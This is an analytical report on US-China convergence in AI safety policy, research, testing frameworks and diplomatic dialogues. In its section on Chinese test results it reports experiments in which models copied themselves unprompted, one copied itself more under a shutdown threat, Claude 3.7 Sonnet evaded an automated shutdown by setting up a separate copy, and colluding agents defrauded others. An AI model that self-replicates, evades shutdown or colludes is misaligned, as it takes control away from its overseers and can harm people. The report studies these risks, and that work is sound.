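*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including government policies, company white papers and papers announcing new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals line by line and identified 430 passages about AI risks or governance. For each topic, they called the overlap strong if nearly all the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

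The two countries agreed fairly broadly about risks. Overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on users knowing too little about the systems they use. It was moderate on bias, weak cybersecurity, dangerous abilities and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. Privacy was the only major risk with weak overlap. The countries agreed less about what to do. Both favoured consulting a wide range of people and using AI to improve safety, but they differed on risk assessments, disclosure and legal liability.

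The moderate rating for dangerous abilities obscures an important difference. American documents addressed how much an AI model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, beyond what that person could already find on the internet. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, tested models on hazardous chemicals, but treated them as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents also contained much more about models that might copy themselves or escape human control.

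Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents at a single point, April 2024, so their study cannot show whether the two countries were converging. It also relies heavily on one American document, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since revoked. Only three of the 14 American documents came from companies, compared with 13 of the 30 Chinese ones.

Newer Chinese documents are closer to the American view of dangerous abilities. In September 2025 TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, updated its AI Safety Governance Framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework covers weapons of mass destruction, and that the update made preventing a loss of human control one of its principles. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the new version also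 dealt more fully with catastrophic risks and open-source models. TC260 issued a third version in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. CAICT added frontier risks to its own safety tests in February 2026, according to issue #26 of the newsletter.

However, a government can recognise a danger without giving it priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that humans might lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The US government has moved in the opposite direction, at least in the language it uses.

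### The meaning of *anquan*

Two governments can use the same words for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, took official texts on AI from the US, the EU and China, dating from 2023 to 2025, and mapped which terms appeared close together. Their score for a pair of terms x and y is

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

where p(x) is the share of 15-word stretches of text that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The fraction inside the square brackets is an observed-to-expected ratio, like the one for joint papers. The score is 1 for terms that only ever appear together, 0 for terms that appear together as often as chance would predict, and −1 for terms that never do.

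| | US | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected term, with the share of other terms it links to | risk (39%) | *anquan*, safety or security (29%) | high risk (37%) |
| Closest neighbours of "safety", with scores | robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | stability (0.24), evaluation or testing (0.23) | health (0.52), security (0.32) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the US and China regulate different things under the same name. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the US as a system to improve, and China as part of the infrastructure of a stable society. Guo and Zhang argue that these differences explain why agreement on principles has produced so little agreement on rules.

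Part of the contrast comes from the Chinese language. *Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a Chinese passage about national security or data security affects the results for *anquan*, while an English passage about security would not affect the results for "safety". The samples also contain different kinds of text, such as a binding law for the EU and an executive order for the US. The study is therefore better evidence that the governments have different priorities than that they cannot understand each other.

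The ambiguity of *anquan* still causes practical problems. A Chinese company that reports *anquan* testing may have checked whether its model helps people make weapons, whether it produces banned political content, or whether hackers can break into it. Anyone who translates *anquan* as "safety" in all three cases will overestimate how much Chinese and American developers have in common.

### Growth in Chinese safety research

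Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models in the six months to spring 2024, a large share of them from 11 research groups. By mid-2026 the figure was 50–60 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which uses a database that Concordia maintains. The same article puts output in 2023 at a couple of papers a month. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier count unless output jumped at the end of that year, so the two counts may define safety differently.

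Chinese safety research more than tripled in about two years. Joint papers had already been falling as a share of Chinese research for several years, so the increase did not depend on a growing number of American partners. The figures cover only China, so they cannot show whether it is catching up with the US.

### What Chinese researchers test and find

In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a template for developers. Its "red lines" are outcomes that developers should never allow, and its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. The framework bases both lines on where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities the harm would require.

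Shanghai AI Lab released its own test results the same month. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) evaluates 18 models from Chinese, American and French companies for seven risks: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. No model crossed a red line. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out the same result for biological and chemical risks. None crossed it for hacking or uncontrolled AI research.

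Many of the methods came from the US or the UK. The researchers ran some tests with Inspect, free software from the UK's AI Security Institute. The framework recommends two American sets of biology questions, WMDP and LAB-Bench. The laboratory tested hacking ability with Cybench, a set of exercises that a Stanford team designed.

The laboratory also ran its own experiments. In one, 10 malicious AI agents tried to defraud 100 ordinary ones on a simulated social network. When DeepSeek's R1 model controlled the malicious agents, they defrauded 41 of the 100 if they could coordinate and 17 if they had to work separately.

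In another experiment, an AI agent had to keep an online service running as demand grew, and was not told to copy itself. Over ten runs each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude models copied themselves every time. Qwen always made more copies than it needed, and the Claude models never did. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in nine runs out of ten, but in only two when the researchers told it not to use any of the system's resources. When they also threatened to shut it down, it copied itself in three. Shanghai AI Lab presents this increase as a response to pressure to survive, but a difference of one run in ten could easily be chance.

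*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) updated the work on five of the seven risks. It reported that emergent misalignment, in which training on bad data in one subject makes a model dishonest in others, can occur when only 1–5% of the data is bad. Researchers outside China had described the problem only a year earlier, so the idea reached China quickly. The update also includes a harder self-replication test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped by setting up a separate copy in seven of ten runs. That model was a year old by then, and the other models in this test were also from mid-2025 or earlier.

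These reports are strong evidence that Chinese researchers can obtain and adapt foreign tests, but weaker evidence that they run the tests as well as the people who designed them. In both, the researchers acknowledge that they may not have drawn out the models' full abilities. One way to check would be to compare the Chinese teams' scores with those that American and British testers get for the same models on the same tasks. If the Chinese scores were consistently lower, missing know-how would be a plausible reason.

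The finding that no model crossed a red line is also out of date. In August 2026, Concordia AI reported that risk scores on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### How many developers publish policies and results

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish one, including the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Twelve companies worldwide had published one by December 2025, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues. None of the three Chinese developers had, and apparently neither had five of the other 17 companies that made the promise.

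The leading American developers are well ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the US and EU approached. But it describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes the final decision.

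Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has since worked with Concordia AI on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the Shanghai framework to models that anyone can download. Once a company releases a model's weights, it can no longer block users or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend more cautious thresholds before release. Their framework reads as guidance for all developers of open-weight models rather than a promise about Z.AI's own models, so it only partly fulfils the commitment from Seoul.

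Chinese developers also publish few test results. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues cite a Concordia survey in which only three of 13 had published the results of any risk evaluation. In the US, OpenAI and Anthropic report tests for dangerous abilities in the documents that accompany new models. Nobody seems to have surveyed American developers in the same way, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

A company may test its models even if it publishes no results. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without releasing the results. Secret tests do little to spread skills, however, because no one outside the company can learn from them or point out mistakes.

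Losing contact with American researchers might explain some of this gap, but there are simpler explanations. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. Several people told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions leave Chinese developers with less computing power for testing. This is plausible, since thorough tests take a lot of computing power, but Chinese companies also have an obvious interest in blaming the restrictions.

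Chinese AI companies may be changing their behaviour. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 model, a new safety department at ByteDance, and efforts to limit the use of Kimi for hacking.

### Voluntary promises and compulsory tests

Publishing a safety framework began as a voluntary practice in the US. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and other companies followed. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. But voluntary norms can also weaken. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems.

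China began with compulsory rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. They must show, among other things, that the models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and are reasonably reliable. A national standard from April 2025 gives detailed criteria for these assessments and covers 31 kinds of risk. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies that need approval have good reason to follow it.

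A Chinese developer has a clearer legal duty to test a model before release than most American developers do. But the Asia Society found that Chinese authorities still concentrate on whether models produce politically sensitive content, not on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes a study that found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. A model could pass the compulsory tests because it refuses to discuss banned subjects, even if nobody has checked whether it could help someone make a weapon.

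Chinese regulation of the most advanced models relies more on trust. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview in which the law professor Zhang Linghan explained that the rules do not require regular red-teaming (testers trying to make a model misbehave). They depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on prompt reports to the government. CAICT runs its own tests but does not name most models in the results, so it is hard for companies to learn how their competitors did.

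In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, agreeing to assess models before release and test them throughout their life cycle. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which also covers the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". The wording is close to that of the Seoul commitments, but few results have been published, which suggests that signing has changed the companies' behaviour less than one might hope.

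Developers in both countries accept in principle that they should test a model before releasing it. In China the pressure to do so comes mostly from the government, while in the US it has come from competitors, public opinion and, recently, state law. Losing American coauthors should therefore affect China's compulsory tests less than voluntary ones, which a company might run only because respected researchers elsewhere do.

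### Authors, training and informal help

The main Chinese reports on frontier risks have no authors with American addresses, so none would count as a joint paper. All 36 people credited on the Shanghai laboratory's 2025 report worked there or at Concordia AI, and all 21 authors of the 2026 update give the laboratory as their affiliation. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another broad set of frontier-risk tests, has 21 authors, who list only Chinese institutions. The open-weight framework has eight contributors, all from Concordia AI or Z.AI.

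The papers do not list the authors' degrees, so one would have to search their CVs to learn how many trained in the US. At least one important figure, Zhou Bowen, the scientific director of the 2025 report, earned his doctorate at the University of Colorado Boulder. He also chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI, and has suggested that countries recognise each other's test results. A single researcher with foreign experience could therefore affect national standards, even if he no longer writes papers with Americans.

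The acknowledgements show more contact than the author lists do. Tse and colleagues thank Stephen Casper, who has worked on AI safety at MIT, for comments on their framework. They also discussed it at a workshop in Paris and another in Shanghai, which Concordia AI held with FAR.AI, a research organisation based in California. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who also commented on the framework, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) along with researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere.

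Nobody seems to have published a count of joint US-China papers on AI safety, though some certainly exist. One is by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, who are at three Chinese universities and Williams College in Massachusetts. They urge Chinese regulators to make frontier safety frameworks compulsory, a clear example of coauthors trying to carry a norm from one country to the other. But they based their case on public documents, so a purely Chinese team could have made much the same proposal.

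### Rival explanations for convergence

Open publication explains the spread of ideas and test materials at least as well as coauthorship does. At a meeting of Chinese safety researchers described in The Cognitive Revolution, speakers cited earlier work by METR and Redwood Research, two American safety organisations, and by the UK's AI Security Institute. One large Chinese technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussions of AI safety and writes a daily report. Less of this material travels from China to the United States. According to the same article, no American outlet covered the opening of a safety institute at China's top university.

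Some convergence would probably have happened without any contact. Chinese and American developers build similar models, which can write malicious code or mislead users in similar ways, so engineers in each country can notice the same problems independently. In early 2026, after many Chinese companies and local governments adopted an AI agent called OpenClaw, Chinese agencies warned that it could delete important files and restricted its use in government offices and state-owned companies.

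Imitation and regulation, as well as coauthorship, can make safety documents alike, so a resemblance between a safety framework in Shanghai and one in San Francisco is weak evidence of how the ideas spread. Detailed similarities, such as the use of the same software and test questions, are better evidence that ideas or methods passed between the countries. They don't necessarily show that researchers worked together, because anyone can download evaluation software such as Inspect for free.

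Earlier research ties might still have helped, if the people who now follow American safety research most closely once studied or worked in the US. Some of today's convergence would then result from those stronger ties, and it could slow as fewer young researchers move between the countries.

A better test would compare Chinese laboratories with each other. If coauthorship matters, laboratories whose staff wrote more papers with Americans in the 2010s should have adopted frontier-risk tests earlier than laboratories of similar size and quality with fewer American coauthors. Researchers would also have to control for subject matter, because a laboratory that works on large language models has more reason to test them and may also have had more American partners. Until someone does this, researchers also cannot conclude from convergence that the loss of ties did no harm. Chinese developers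 might have started publishing their results sooner if more of their staff had worked with American testers.

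## Records of direct US-China exchanges on AI safety

American and Chinese researchers can also discuss safety without writing papers together. Several groups hold Track II dialogues, in which researchers and former officials from rival countries meet without speaking for their governments. In 2026 the two governments also began new talks. These meetings could make up for some of the lost joint research. They are probably most useful for spreading ideas, but they are a poor way to teach anyone how to test a model. They may also help spread norms a little, because many participants have influence at home.

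### Dialogues between researchers

The longest-running dialogue is between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. China Focus reports that it began in October 2019 and has held 12 rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts. It continued through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US president, according to the same report. Private foundations pay for the dialogue, so neither government can end it by cutting its funding.

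Its main product is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, with American and Chinese definitions side by side. The organisers published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It could prevent misunderstandings like those over *anquan*, which means both safety and security, but it doesn't commit anyone to anything. China Focus considers the glossary's definitions more precise than the US government's own and points out that nothing passes them on to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops American technical standards.

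The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are more technical. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has convened five of them since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves autonomously and helping to develop weapons. The Shanghai session of July 2025 dealt with deception by AI. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, took part.

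A red line is closer to a safety norm than a glossary is, because developers can violate it, but the participants have no power to punish those who do.

Two other projects involve many countries besides the US and China. The Singapore Consensus is a list of safety research priorities from a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025. It has 88 signatories from 11 countries. Agreeing on which problems deserve study is much easier than agreeing on when a company must delay a product, so the signatures are weak evidence of shared norms. The International AI Safety Report, which surveys research on what AI can do and how it might cause harm, also has American and Chinese contributors. Writing a long report together probably involves more detailed argument about evidence than a two-day meeting, so this is the closest of these projects to ordinary coauthorship.

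### Chinese partners and brokers

Scientists from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. China Focus calls it a "research network", and its members include CAICT, an institute that is part of the industry ministry and runs its own safety tests. The Carnegie Endowment describes the association as a "loose coalition" rather than an independent institute, so foreign researchers who want to discuss safety with China may still have to deal with its members one by one.

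Because the association is close to the government, its members have a good chance of getting useful things they learn abroad into Chinese policy. But that closeness also means American researchers may not know whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion or the government's position, which limits how far they can rely on a joint statement.

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that produces much of the reporting on Chinese safety work, is a clearer example of a broker. Its founder, Brian Tse, was previously affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Concordia has written reports with the Carnegie Endowment and hosted the safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024 and 2025. It also helped write the risk frameworks of Shanghai AI Lab and the developer Z.AI.

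China Focus argues that this network can survive political trouble because former members of the Oxford centre now work at many organisations, including Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. But the network still depends on people from one centre. If Chinese authorities told Concordia AI to stop working with foreigners, several channels would weaken at once, and a former colleague in London could not easily replace it in Beijing.

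### Whether the dialogues reached laboratories

Nobody seems to have traced a change in a company's conduct to one of these dialogues. The best circumstantial evidence comes from Shanghai AI Lab, which co-hosted the July 2025 IDAIS session. That same month it published a framework with its own red lines, along with tests for self-replication, deception and help with weapons, dangers it was also discussing with foreign scientists.

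But the dialogue may not have caused the tests. American companies had been publishing policies on similar dangers since September 2023, six months before the Beijing statement, and researchers in Shanghai could have read them. The laboratory may also have hosted the session because its researchers already cared about these risks. Interviewing the framework's authors about where they got each red line would help settle the question.

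The foreign comments on Z.AI's framework are clearer evidence that outside advice reached a document a major Chinese developer helped write. But the framework doesn't bind Z.AI, and the company could just as well have staged the release of GLM-5.3 in response to customers or Chinese regulators.

The dialogues have had even less visible effect on American policy. According to China Focus, the researchers who take part and the people who advise Congress on AI belong to largely separate professional circles. The advisers mostly come from think tanks concerned with staying ahead of China. China Focus nonetheless concludes that research cooperation on AI governance has intensified since Donald Trump returned to office. Its evidence is mostly a list of meetings and joint documents, which shows continued contact but doesn't establish that anyone has acted on the discussions.

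### Official talks in 2026

The two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to discuss AI. They agreed to set up a dialogue on AI when Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, and official talks resumed after the visit.

The first conversation took place in New York in September. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports the Chinese Commerce Ministry's account that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI during a round of trade talks. Both men are economic officials who can decide whether their countries cooperate, but they would need specialists to work out how to compare safety tests.

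Later that month, Xi went to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the one-page Chinese statement had few details and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

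The incident channel needs rules to be of much use. If an AI model escapes from a test environment in California, someone has to decide whether it is serious enough to report, whom to call in Beijing and how much to reveal. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

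Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to deal with such details in November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, carried by Wallstreetcn, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian spoke to people involved on both sides. It expected the negotiators to discuss what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. It said they would also have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if one side failed to report. It also called for other countries to have a say in how the world governs AI.

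According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described similar plans on 10 November, saying the two countries would use the Shenzhen dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts. Exchanging methods for testing models before release would be the closest official equivalent to what researchers learn from each other in joint work.

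Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the wider Asia-Pacific meeting that day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

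The clearest result was about weapons. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This goes further than a November 2024 agreement, in which Biden and Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it applies to armed forces and places no duty on a company releasing a chatbot. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but it is unclear what these are.

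It is also unclear whether a separate round of the AI dialogue took place in November. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a commentary in Caixin still described the next round as scheduled for that month. The governments may have held it quietly, treated the summit as the occasion for it, or postponed it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The Caixin commentary also argues that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Agreement on that would bring the official talks much closer to the safety norms that concern researchers, but Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead.

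### How far dialogues can replace joint research

Dialogues reach far fewer people than joint research does. About 40 Chinese and American participants attended the third "Track 1.5" dialogue, which mixes officials with people from outside government, in Beijing in August 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists AI as one of its subjects, alongside trade, healthcare and food security. WIRED counted 141 joint papers at NeurIPS in 2025, which would mean about 700 author places if each paper had five authors. Most of those papers were not about safety, though, while everyone at an IDAIS session is there to discuss it.

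The network models from earlier suggest a more favourable comparison. Suppose 20 Americans and 20 Chinese spend two days together and all of them talk to each other. This creates 20 × 20 = 400 ties between the countries, about the same number as 44 joint papers with three authors from each side. Each Chinese participant also hears from 20 Americans, more than enough for a complex contagion that requires two or three contacts. A dialogue can therefore make a strong impression on those who attend.

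Participants in the dialogue may have little support when they go home. The 20 of them may come from 20 institutions, so a professor who returns convinced that developers should test for deception might be the only person in her department who thinks so. The 44 papers would involve up to 132 Chinese researchers, some of them in the same laboratories, where they could support each other. Two days of conversation also create weaker ties than a year of shared work, so the figure of 400 is generous.

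Dialogues with few participants can still influence norms if those participants have authority. The head of a laboratory can tell 50 people to run a new test, and a scientist who advises the government can help make it compulsory. The case histories suggested that norms depend heavily on such decisions. A few dialogues with people in these positions might do as much for norms as hundreds of joint papers on image recognition.

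Testing skills are harder to pass on through dialogues. The Glasgow physicists learned to measure sapphire by working beside a Russian who did it himself, but the people who attend dialogues are mostly not the ones who run AI tests. A director may come home with a good description of a test but be unable to explain why it keeps crashing. Technical workshops, such as those Concordia AI has held with FAR.AI, could do more if they bring in the engineers and give them time to work through an example together.

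Dialogues also rely on ties that participants formed years ago. Andrew Yao, for example, taught at Stanford and Princeton before moving to Tsinghua in 2004. Participants like him already know many of their foreign counterparts and how they argue. Fewer young Chinese researchers now have that experience, so dialogues in the 2040s may be harder to run than today's, even if the same foundations fund them.

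### The argument for sharing safety methods

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other did. The two would share selected information about new threats and ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities. They would treat any binding agreement as a bonus.

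Sheehan expects two benefits. Models in both countries would become safer, which matters because an accident in one could harm the other, and each government would know more about the other's precautions. If American leaders know nothing about Chinese testing, they may assume that Chinese companies are skipping it and conclude that American companies can't risk slowing down either.

These exchanges don't require either side to trust the other. An official can falsely claim to be testing for a danger, but Sheehan argues that a long conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about it. That is plausible, but officials who understand a danger may still not act on it. Soviet scientists worked on biological weapons even though they understood the dangers of their microbes very well. Better information could also increase the pressure to race if it confirmed that the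 other side was being careless.

The exchange would run in both directions. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from China's system for registering and testing models, though he does not want them to copy its controls on speech. He also expects some future advances in testing to come from Chinese researchers. If he is right, it will matter more that little Chinese research reaches American readers.

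His one firm condition is that China must not treat safety as something to trade for American chips. This may be hard to meet in the official talks, because they began inside trade negotiations under the two countries' economic chiefs. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, so Chinese negotiators have an obvious reason to raise chip access.

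### The security case against it

People who want fewer research ties with China also have good arguments, some of which are strongest when applied to AI safety. *Does scientific collaboration with China make America stronger or more vulnerable?*, an exchange Brookings published in November 2026, presents opposing expert views on how open American science should be to China.

The most serious worry is that a good test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability. A set of difficult hacking tasks with automatic scoring can help check whether a model is dangerous, but a developer can also train a model on those tasks, rewarding it each time it breaks in, until it becomes a much better hacker. The skill needed to run the test poses the same risk, because a tester who knows which tools and instructions bring out a model's full abilities also knows how to make the model more effective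 in a real attack.

General safety techniques can also have this effect. RAND, an American research institute, has warned that they may make models more capable. For instance, training models on people's ratings of their answers made them less likely to produce harmful text but also far better at following instructions, which helped turn them into successful products. An army has more use for an AI system that reliably follows instructions, so making a rival's AI more controllable could make the rival more dangerous.

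There is evidence that close collaboration passes on tacit knowledge, which makes joint work valuable for safety but also adds to this worry. Two engineers who spend a month on a safety test will probably also talk about how their companies train models, and export controls can't easily separate the two subjects. Employers and governments can check a paper before it is published, but they can't check a conversation in advance.

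Americans would also have little way of knowing how the shared knowledge was later used. A Chinese university might use a shared method to make chatbots safer, then pass it to a military laboratory without telling its American partner. Bessent has called some Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers are using them in cyberattacks. He thinks the best defence is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Even a report to the incident channel could help a rival, since telling Beijing that a model has escaped a secure test reveals something about what the model can do.

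Close ties may bring little benefit. Chinese researchers already learn safety ideas from published work, and they have built their own tests with free foreign software. If the US reopened machine learning research in general to help safety, it would share a great deal of unrelated knowledge and gain only a few conversations about caution.

### Which exchanges are worth the risk

Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability can be close to building it. He proposes sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability, such as a method that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He thinks Americans should want even an adversary to use such a method. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because there is no agreed unit for safety and a method's effect on capability may become clear only after it has spread. When direct technical exchange seems too risky, he suggests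 discussing broader approaches to testing.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates areas of safety research by the risk of sharing them. It favours work on verification mechanisms and shared protocols. Verification mechanisms would let one country check claims about another's AI, which is useful because the two sides don't trust each other. A rival would learn very little about how to train a stronger model from a protocol for reporting incidents, for example.

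Other proposals apply the same approach to science as a whole. The Quincy Institute argues that blanket cuts rest on an outdated belief that the US is ahead and has little to learn. Because China is now a leading scientific power, cutting ties also keeps Americans from seeing what Chinese laboratories are doing. Wagner and Simon (2026) want to reduce the general suspicion of Chinese partners, but their *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* still include a category of research too risky for any collaboration. Scientists would sort projects by risk instead of relying on vague federal advice.

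The security case against joint work on tests for hacking or biological weapons is therefore convincing, but it is much weaker against agreeing on definitions, reporting rules or ways to check each other's claims. Unfortunately, researchers would learn the most from hands-on contact in the first kind of work. Most exchanges that both governments could accept can take place through documents and formal meetings, so they would replace little of the practical learning from joint research.

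As a compromise, American and Chinese teams could separately run the same test on a model that anyone can download, then compare scores. Neither side would have to reveal a private model or a new method. If one team's scores were much lower, both would learn that it was probably failing to detect dangerous abilities in its own models too. But to help that team improve, the other would have to explain how it got the model to perform better, which is the knowledge security officials would least like to share.
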